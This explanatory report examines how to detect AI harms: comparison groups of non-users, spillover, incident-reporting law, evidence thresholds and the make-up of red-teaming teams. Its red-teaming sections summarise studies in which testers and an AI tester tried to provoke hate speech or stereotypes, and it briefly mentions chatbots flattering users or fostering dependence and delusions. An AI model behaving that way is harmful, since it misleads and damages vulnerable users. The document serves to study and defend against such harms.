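A change of 0.10 standard deviations would move the median person only from the 50th to the 46th percentile of loneliness, which nobody would notice in themselves. An experiment can find this kind of harm, which complaints would miss. But the participants knew they were taking a break, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Of the two-week participants who finished, 81% fully complied. General well-being also did not improve significantly.

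Zhao and colleagues recommend such breaks partly because there are fewer non-users left, which makes it harder to study what happens when people first adopt AI. But people taking a break from AI still differ from people who have lived without it. For example, a programmer who never learned to find bugs by hand won't learn to during a two-week break.

Some communities avoid AI for their own reasons. Futurism's *Amish Romance* reports a historian's estimate that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County, Ohio, are online, and that under 10% of those have tried AI. The Amish also differ from their neighbours in religion, schooling and work, so a simple comparison would reveal little about AI. Checking whether a gap between the two groups widened after AI arrived would be more informative.

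A looser comparison group is easier to find. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared people who posted about AI companions with several other groups, including 17,191 Reddit users from forums about films and cute animals who showed no sign of having engaged with chatbots. Researchers gave each of these users a made-up starting date to compare the same periods across groups. But some of these users may have used a chatbot without mentioning it on Reddit.

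No one seems to have proposed in detail how to recruit a group of non-users and maintain it for years as a check on AI's effects. *It's time for us to talk about creating AI-free spaces*, published in The Conversation in 2023, suggests places without AI, but to protect people rather than to measure its effects. The other proposals either rely on people who still don't use AI, as long-term health studies do, or create non-users briefly, as paid breaks do.

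A permanent group of non-users would raise ethical problems. People paid to avoid AI for ten years could lose jobs because of it, and the payment would tempt poor people most. It would be fairer to recruit people who already avoid AI, pay them only for answering surveys and taking tests, and let them start using it whenever they like. Those who started would also be useful to the study, because researchers would have years of measurements from before and after. Those who kept avoiding AI would still be self-selected, so researchers would have to compare how users and non-users changed over time, not just their scores.

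### When AI's effects reach non-users

Non-users are a poor comparison group if other people's use of AI affects them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an employee who shares AI-generated templates with colleagues in the group without AI. The colleagues' work improves, so AI appears to help less than it does. Indirect exposure can also hide harm, as it did when Kehoe compared lead workers with other men in the same plant, who were exposed to lead too.

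Suppose 800 of a school's 1,000 students use AI, and each scores 10 points lower in an exam as a result. The other 200 score 4 points lower because their classmates no longer discuss homework with them. A researcher could compare the users with non-users in the same school, or compare the whole school with a similar one where students don't use AI.

| | Non-users in the same school | Similar school without AI |
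|---|---|---|
| Measured loss per user | 6 points | 10 points |
| Measured loss per non-user | Assumed to be 0 | 4 points |
| Estimated total loss | 4,800 points | 8,800 points |

The first comparison misses 45% of the harm, including all the harm to non-users. Comparing whole schools, firms or towns would address this, as Braghieri and colleagues did with Facebook's arrival at colleges. A company could release a product to randomly chosen towns first, though people who work, study or chat across town boundaries would still make the difference between towns with and without the product less clear.

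Spillover is one reason to be careful with small or null results from experiments on individuals. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, criticise summaries of social media research that prioritise randomised trials and conclude that people worry too much. Such trials, like the Facebook experiments, can miss effects that a technology has had on everyone. Trials can also exaggerate effects. People who know they have been denied AI may become discouraged and work less hard, which would make AI look more helpful than it is.

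### What the law requires

Laws on AI incidents mostly require companies to report to governments. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the same pattern in other industries, where businesses usually have to report and members of the public may do so if they wish. In December 2026 the main rules treat harmed non-users as follows:

| Rule | Who must report or share data | Can a harmed non-user file a report? |
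|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that provide or deploy them | Yes, a complaint that someone has broken the Act |
| EU code for general-purpose AI models | Developers that have signed it | Possibly, through the developer |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes, to the platform, about illegal content |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Yes, but only about a "critical safety incident" |
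| Proposed Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | No |

The AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. EU lawmakers have moved to postpone the main rules for these systems until December 2027 or later. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also report serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues object that the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would consider serious, and that no authority has to combine or publish the reports. The Act also lets anyone complain to a national authority if they have grounds to think someone has breached it, but a parent whose child has gradually become dependent on a chatbot may have no breach to report.

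The code of practice describes how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act, including by monitoring their models after release and making it easier for users and other people to report serious incidents. A report from a user's relative may therefore go first to the developer, which has a stake in how it is interpreted.

The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers studying risks to society request internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This could help with harms like Grok's images on X, but the Act covers a chatbot only if it counts as a platform or search engine. Anyone can notify a platform of illegal content, so a woman without an account could ask X to remove a faked picture. But the right to complain to a regulator about a platform's violations of the Act belongs to people who use the service.

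California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and members of the public can report them too. The law also protects certain employees who warn about catastrophic risks, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally. But SB 53 covers only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. It would not protect an employee who warned that a chatbot was making millions of people slightly lonelier. A similar New York law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in 2027. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports.

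In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" between nations covering human oversight of AI, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents. Britain plans to pursue it while chairing the G20 in 2027, and could use the negotiations to argue for a public reporting channel.

None of these laws gives relatives, teachers or doctors a clear way to report a slow harm. A reporting channel for them would need simple questions. Sidhu and colleagues note that limited technical knowledge can stop people from reporting, and a rejected tenant may not even know that the landlord used software. NIST found that even people who work on monitoring repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

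### How much evidence before acting

In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, Orben and Matias (2025) argue that research on digital products is too slow to protect people. According to the University of Cambridge, they describe a cycle in which companies spend too little on safety research and leave it to scientists who lack money and data. The scientists can't produce strong evidence in time, so governments struggle to regulate, and companies then have even less reason to fund the research.

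Orben and Matias mainly propose accepting weaker evidence for starting to test a solution, so that researchers could try out a safer design while still investigating the harm. Panels of affected people, members of the public or experts would decide how much evidence was enough, and would ask for less if a company obstructed research or hid its own safety tests. Obstruction doesn't show that a product is dangerous, but without this rule a company could delay action by withholding data. Orben and Matias also want registries where the public can report harms, and suggest that existing records of deaths or domestic violence could note whether digital technology was involved, much as new codes introduced in 1999 did for opioid deaths.

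Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* takes up the idea of a public list of possible harms that would be serious if real. Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products, would help collect people's accounts and then design studies with the people who sent them, an approach it calls participatory science. A few severe incidents would be enough to put a suspected harm on the list, and it would move up, down or off the list as evidence came in. Being listed would be a reason to study the problem or design a fix, but Consumer Reports would want much stronger evidence before treating the harm as established.

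The public may misread such a list. The suspicion that the MMR vaccine caused autism would have belonged on it in 1998, because it would have been very bad if true. Listing it might have hastened the large studies that found no link, but it might also have frightened more parents. Each entry would have to show how strong the evidence is and when investigators expect an answer.

### Two thresholds instead of one

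Reports from the public are easy to collect, but many will be false alarms. An agency can avoid choosing between false alarms and missed harms by setting a low threshold for investigating and a high one for acting.

American vaccine monitoring already works roughly this way. Dai and colleagues describe how officials compare the number of reports of a side effect with its usual frequency. Unusually frequent reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart) after COVID-19 vaccination were a reason to collect better data and notify people.

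Suppose an AI agency receives 1,000 reports of suspected harm a year, of which 20 are real. It first selects 90% of the real harms and 20% of the harmless patterns for a proper investigation. Of these, it confirms 80% of the real harms and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless patterns.

| | Real harms | Harmless patterns | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicions received | 20 | 980 | 2% |
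| Investigated | 18 | 196 | 8% |
| Acted on | 14 | 4 | 79% |

More than nine in ten investigations find nothing, yet most of the agency's actions are justified. If each investigation costs $50,000, the fruitless ones cost about $10 million a year. Developers could fund the investigations through a levy, but an independent body would have to choose what to investigate. Otherwise the arrangement would resemble the one that left Kehoe and the lead industry in charge of lead research.

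These figures depend on the second stage using different evidence from the first. An investigator who only rereads the reports will probably repeat the reporters' mistakes. If relatives report that a chatbot is causing delusions, investigators would next compare hospital admissions between heavier and lighter chatbot users who are otherwise similar. If teachers report that students are learning less, investigators would compare exam results between schools where AI came into use at different times. Outside testers could check whether the system behaves as people say it does.

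The first stage should count independent accounts, because a television programme or a campaign can produce hundreds of similar reports in a week. It should also consider severity, since three credible reports of suicides may justify an investigation that 300 reports of annoying replies would not.

How much evidence an agency needs before acting should depend on how much harm or disruption the action could cause and whether the agency can undo it. Returning a model to an earlier version causes little disruption and can be reversed, as OpenAI showed with GPT-4o, so moderate evidence may be enough. Withdrawing a tool that people rely on for medical advice could itself cause harm, so it needs stronger evidence.

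An investigation also needs a deadline. Without one, the necessary research may never happen, as with leaded gasoline after 1926. An agency could say at the start how long it will investigate, what result would make it act, and what it will do if the company withholds the data.

If the agency recorded who reported each suspected harm and what its investigation found, it could eventually calculate what share of reports from users, relatives, teachers and employees were correct, which the historical cases don't show. It would also have to investigate a random sample of the reports it had set aside, since some of those harms would be real.

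## Choosing who tests AI systems before and after release

An agency that investigates reports of harm has to wait for the harm to happen. Red teaming, which means searching a system for ways it can cause harm, can find some faults before release. Developers use their own staff for this, and also hire outside experts, pay online workers and invite members of the public. The choice of testers affects what they find, although some harms can't be found in any short test.

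### What a short test can find

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found time limits from 30 minutes to two weeks. In that time, testers can find faults that appear in a system's replies, such as a wrong dose of medicine, an insulting stereotype or somebody's private data, but they can't find out whether students who use the system for two years learn less.

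Detecting small effects also takes many people. The fall in loneliness among people paid to give up AI was 0.10 standard deviations, and a simple comparison of two groups would need about 1,600 people in each to have a good chance of detecting it. Twenty testers could not reliably detect it, however perceptive they were.

Before release, testers can notice behaviour that might cause harm over time, such as a chatbot praising every plan or discouraging people from calling a friend. They can report their suspicions, as some of OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o, but only monitoring for harm after release can show how the behaviour affects people.

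Red teaming also can't show how common a fault is, because testers look for faults and ordinary users mostly don't. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues at the research institute Data & Society conducted 26 interviews and observed three public red-teaming events. An auditing expert they call David gave the example of an image generator that draws every nurse as a white woman. He thought this might matter less if nobody used it to draw nurses, and testers in a laboratory can't know whether people will.

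Testers may therefore search in the wrong places. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) compared three sets of red-team conversations with conversations that real users had flagged for undesired behaviour. About 30% of the flagged conversations fell into a group about advice and recommendations, compared with fewer than 1% of the red-team conversations. Users may have flagged many replies for being useless rather than harmful, and the systems were early ones. Still, a team that spends its time on crime and hate speech is unlikely to find the problems that arise when people ask for everyday advice.

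### What lay people add to experts' lists

Before testing starts, somebody has to decide what to look for. In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked 295 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups to think of a use for AI and imagine how it could harm people if someone misused it or it worked badly.

When participants considered misuse and unintended consequences, 35% described social or psychological harms, such as manipulation, and 33% described economic ones. Mun and colleagues compared the answers with experts' lists. Participants added or gave more detail on some harms, including a loss of trust in institutions such as medicine. The experts had also listed environmental harm, which fewer than 2% of participants raised, and the treatment of workers who label data, which participants also seldom mentioned.

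So each group had gaps that the other could partly fill. But nobody checked which of the harms the participants imagined later happened. The participants were also lay people rather than non-users, so the study is evidence for consulting people without technical training, whether or not they use AI. Consulting them would be most useful for planning a test, since spending 25 minutes imagining harms takes much less time than a red-teaming exercise.

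### Does a tester's background change the verdict?

After a tester gets a worrying reply, someone has to judge whether it is harmful. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked a varied group of Americans to judge 350 conversations with an early chatbot. They kept the answers of 104 people who seemed to have done the work carefully, each of whom had judged every conversation. The group's majority verdict differed from that of the company's safety experts on 34% of the conversations. The experts called about 105 conversations unsafe that the majority did not, and the majority called about 14 unsafe that the experts did not.

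This favours experts if the aim is to miss as little as possible. But a majority vote can hide a warning from a minority. If 40 of the 104 people call a conversation unsafe and the rest call it safe, the verdict is "safe", even if most of the 40 belong to the group that the chatbot insulted. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found that younger raters were more likely to call a conversation unsafe, and that South Asian, Latino and Indigenous raters were more likely to do so than white raters. It recommends recruiting widely and, when money is short, asking more people to judge fewer conversations each.

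The STAR study examined whether members of a group are better at testing for attacks on that group. In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, many of them designed to provoke hate speech or stereotypes about people of a particular sex or race. Other participants then judged the replies.

| Type of reply | Called a violation by members of the group | Called a violation by other people |
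|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% |

Only the difference for hate speech was statistically significant. Across both types, members flagged 45% of the conversations. The paper gives the figure for other people as 39% in one place and 30% in another, so the size of the overall gap is uncertain. Members were more likely to object to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes.

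However, members of the group were not significantly better at provoking such replies. Their background seems to have affected how they judged a reply more than their ability to obtain one. A developer could therefore have other testers provoke the replies and members of the group judge them.

In a more recent study, *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of age, sex and ethnicity to judge 1,000 images together with the requests that produced them. The average differences between groups were small. A Black rater would give a higher harm score than a white rater 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

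Small average differences can still change whether a particular picture gets flagged. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters from one group and compared them with panels drawn from everyone else. Of the 450 pictures in the bias category, panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters flagged between 24 and 28 that the other panels passed. Two automated filters and raters trained in the company's safety policy also passed many pictures that the varied group considered biased, though they did better on sexually explicit pictures.

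The researchers chose pictures because earlier raters had disagreed about them, so the gaps would probably be smaller in an ordinary sample. They also didn't record the policy raters' backgrounds. Those raters may have passed the pictures because of who they were or because of what they were trained to look for.

The chatbot and image studies both show that replacing the judges changes which faults a company finds. In the chatbot study, safety experts flagged more than the lay majority, while in the image study, trained raters flagged fewer biased pictures than lay people. These results may not conflict, because the studies used different material and different rules for combining the answers. Neither study had an independent measure of harm, so we can't tell whether the people who flagged more were better at detecting harm or had a lower threshold for flagging it.

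Asking people to test for prejudice against themselves has a drawback. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), Kim, Lim and colleagues worked with 20 South Koreans who had experienced prejudice because they attended universities outside Seoul. In 45-minute sessions, the participants made 82 attempts to get a chatbot to express that prejudice and judged that 52 had succeeded. They based many of the attempts on their own experiences. The study had no comparison group of graduates from prestigious universities, who might have succeeded as often.

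The participants' distress rose sharply during the session. The researchers had excluded applicants who showed signs of trauma, but they still recommended follow-up support for five of the 20. Many participants nevertheless felt they were protecting other people, and 14 wanted more time. All 20 had named the chatbots they usually used, so their special knowledge came from belonging to the group, not from avoiding AI.

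### Users who audit a system after release

Users sometimes start an audit unprompted. In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo previews often showed a white face and cropped out a Black one. They posted pairs of faces to see which one the software chose. Twitter had checked the software for racial and gender bias before release and found none.

The company tested the software again and reported in 2021 that it favoured white people over Black people by 4 percentage points and women over men by 8. The company then stopped using the software for most pictures. Users had been right that it was biased, but it took a systematic test to show that the bias was much smaller than the most popular examples suggested.

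In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (2022), DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues used interviews, diaries and workshops to study how users look for harmful behavior in algorithms. Participants' own experiences of prejudice guided where they searched, and they understood their findings better when they discussed them with others. In *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam, Gordon and colleagues gave 17 people without technical training a tool for examining a filter that detects abusive comments. The participants found problems that experts had already documented and others that had received little attention, such as the filter flagging slurs that minorities had reclaimed.

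These audits examined older and simpler systems than today's chatbots, but the principle probably still holds for faults that people can see and compare. Users of a public preview tool could all try the same photographs. Private conversations and decisions about other people are much harder to compare.

### Why the same searchers find less over time

Software companies have long paid outsiders to report security faults, through schemes called bug bounties. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) studied these schemes in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* and found that each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of faults in a given program. They suggest that people bring different skills and ways of thinking, so a newcomer may quickly find faults that an experienced searcher would never find.

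The chance of finding a fault also fell as a scheme aged, roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since its launch. By that formula, the chance after ten months is about 40% of what it was after one month. It falls partly because researchers move to newer schemes and partly because they have already found the easy faults. Maillart and colleagues recommend moving researchers between schemes so that each scheme gets new ones.

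People from distant fields can be especially useful for some problems. In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010) examined 166 scientific problems that companies posted on the website InnoCentive, which attracted more than 12,000 scientists. Scientists were more likely to submit a winning solution when the problem was further from their own field. Women, who were often less central to the scientific establishment, also did better than men.

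This result is some of the best evidence for outsiders, but it doesn't show that ignorance helps. The scientists chose which problems to attempt, and a physicist who enters a chemistry contest probably has a particular idea. They were experts in something, and the companies could check whether their solutions worked. For AI, the result would favour inviting a pharmacist or an accountant to test a system over someone chosen only for never having used one.

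### Estimating what everyone missed

Two groups that search separately can estimate how many faults neither has found. The method, capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. A biologist catches and marks 40 fish in a lake, releases them, and later catches 30. If 12 of the 30 have marks, about 40% of the lake's fish are marked, so the lake has about 100 fish.

Suppose insiders find 40 faults in an AI system, outsiders find 30, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is:

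insiders' faults × outsiders' faults ÷ shared faults = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two groups have found 40 + 30 − 12, or 58, different faults out of an estimated 100, so about 42 remain. With numbers this small, the estimate could easily be off by chance alone, and the true total could be as low as 65 or as high as 130.

The estimate assumes that every fault is equally easy to find and that finding a fault in one search doesn't change the chance of finding it in the other. Neither assumption is likely to hold for AI systems. The table shows how the estimate can go wrong when the two groups still find 40 and 30 faults.

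| Situation | Shared faults | Faults known | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent searches | 12 | 58 | 100 | 100 |
| Another 50 faults that neither group could find | 12 | 58 | 100 | 150 |
| Both groups look in the same places | 24 | 46 | 50 | 100 |
| The groups divide up the work | 3 | 67 | 400 | 100 |

In the second row, the extra 50 faults might appear only after months of use. Neither group could find them, so they don't affect the calculation, and the estimate is too low by a third. In the third row, both groups may have read the same list of known problems. Their large overlap makes them appear to have found nearly everything, when more than half the faults remain.

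Capture–recapture is therefore most useful as a warning. If it suggests that many faults remain, and the groups didn't divide up the work, a developer has good reason to keep searching. A low estimate may only mean that the groups tend to miss the same faults. The groups also have to agree on what counts as the same fault, because two rude replies could have one cause or two.

### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

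Outside testers may depend on the developer almost as much as its staff do. Singh and colleagues found that developers often pay red teamers and require them to sign confidentiality agreements. An academic they interviewed pointed out that she, unlike some other testers, didn't need the work to make a living. A policy expert suggested that governments and charitable foundations should pay testers instead, to avoid the conflict of interest.

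Whoever writes the testing instructions also influences the result. Feffer and colleagues gave 45 versions of red-teaming instructions to an AI tester, which made 22,500 attempts to obtain harmful replies. Its success rate varied with features such as the instructions' length and how precisely they named the risk. The researchers conclude that the range of risks a test covers is "a design decision rather than a discovery". A developer could pay independent testers and let them publish everything, but still avoid an awkward subject by leaving it out of the instructions.

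Giving outside testers complete freedom would not obviously improve the tests. Weidinger and colleagues found that testers with open-ended instructions did not cover a wider range of subjects than those with detailed ones, and tended to concentrate on subjects such as malicious use and personal data. As a sensible compromise, the developer could set half the questions, to cover known risks, and the outsiders could set the other half.

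Confidentiality agreements can keep faults from the developer as well as the public. Some contracted testers told Singh and colleagues that they had avoided discussing a safety problem with the company because the agreement might then have prevented them from writing about it. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so people who test without a contract could lose their accounts or face legal action if they expose a fault. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbor to protect people who test systems in good faith.

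Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose borrowing more from software security. Outsiders would report flaws in a standard form and follow agreed rules, and developers would run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of harm and protect researchers from legal threats. A shared centre would send each report to every company affected, because a flaw in one model often exists in others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes protecting researchers from losing their accounts as well as from lawsuits, but only if they disclose faults responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Developers could promise this protection in their terms of service without waiting for a law.

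Developers have reasonable objections to outside testing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) finds that outside evaluators typically get limited access, information and time. It also says that more access could strain a company's staff and could, though this is unlikely, lead to leaks. Publishing a dangerous fault before the developer has fixed it could help criminals. Outside experts are also expensive. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that her team red-teamed only major releases, because testing every small change would cost too much and slow its experiments.

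Better procedures can address much of the security objection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators could be vetted and use company-managed devices while the company logs what they do. It also recommends agreeing on access and on safeguards for evaluators' independence before the work begins. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that secure facilities allow closer outside scrutiny with little loss of security, but that companies have not done everything possible. Publishing findings after a fixed delay would give the developer time to fix a fault without letting it suppress the finding. Many tests need no special access, since anyone can check whether a public chatbot gives bad advice about debt.

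Online workers and volunteers are cheaper than experts, but Singh and colleagues report that workers paid per task take shortcuts, such as repeating one question with a few words changed. Paying by the hour, as the STAR study did, removes that incentive.

### A mixed team

None of these studies compared heavy users with non-users as red teamers, so any recommended mix is partly guesswork. Singh and colleagues explain the trade-off well: testers who know too little about a system don't know where to look, while those who know it too well may become complacent and search only for familiar faults. *Reality Check* (2025) likewise treats testing by the public as an addition to expert red teaming, not a replacement. A team of 20 for a general-purpose chatbot might look like this:

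| Testers | Number | What they add | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 6 | Knowledge of the system's habits and of changes between versions | Faults they have come to accept |
| Light users | 4 | The questions and misunderstandings of ordinary users | Faults that take skill to find |
| Non-users affected by the system | 5 | Experience of harm from other people's use, or of prejudice | Faults in private conversations |
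| Domain specialists | 5 | The ability to recognise wrong advice in medicine, law or teaching | Problems outside their discipline |

Heavy users get the largest share because this kind of test looks for faults in the output, and frequent users are often good at recognising them. A few of the 20 should also have training in testing AI. One practitioner complained to Singh and colleagues that companies recruit people who don't know how to test AI and then trust their results. The affected non-users should include people with a specific connection to the system, such as partners of heavy users or people shown in faked pictures.

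The mix of testers should depend on the product. Most people harmed by tenant-screening software never operate it, so rejected applicants and housing lawyers should replace most of the heavy users. A programming assistant needs more heavy users, along with people who maintain the code it produces. At least half of any team should be paid by someone other than the developer, since even a team with the right mix of users and non-users could still depend entirely on one company.

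The four groups should work separately and combine their lists afterwards. Otherwise the overlap between the lists will be of little use for estimating what the groups missed. Testers from communities that face prejudice could choose whether to provoke hostile replies or only judge them, and should be able to stop without losing pay.

The developer should replace about a third of the team at each major release. This would bring in new testers while keeping enough people who remember the old faults to check whether those faults have returned.
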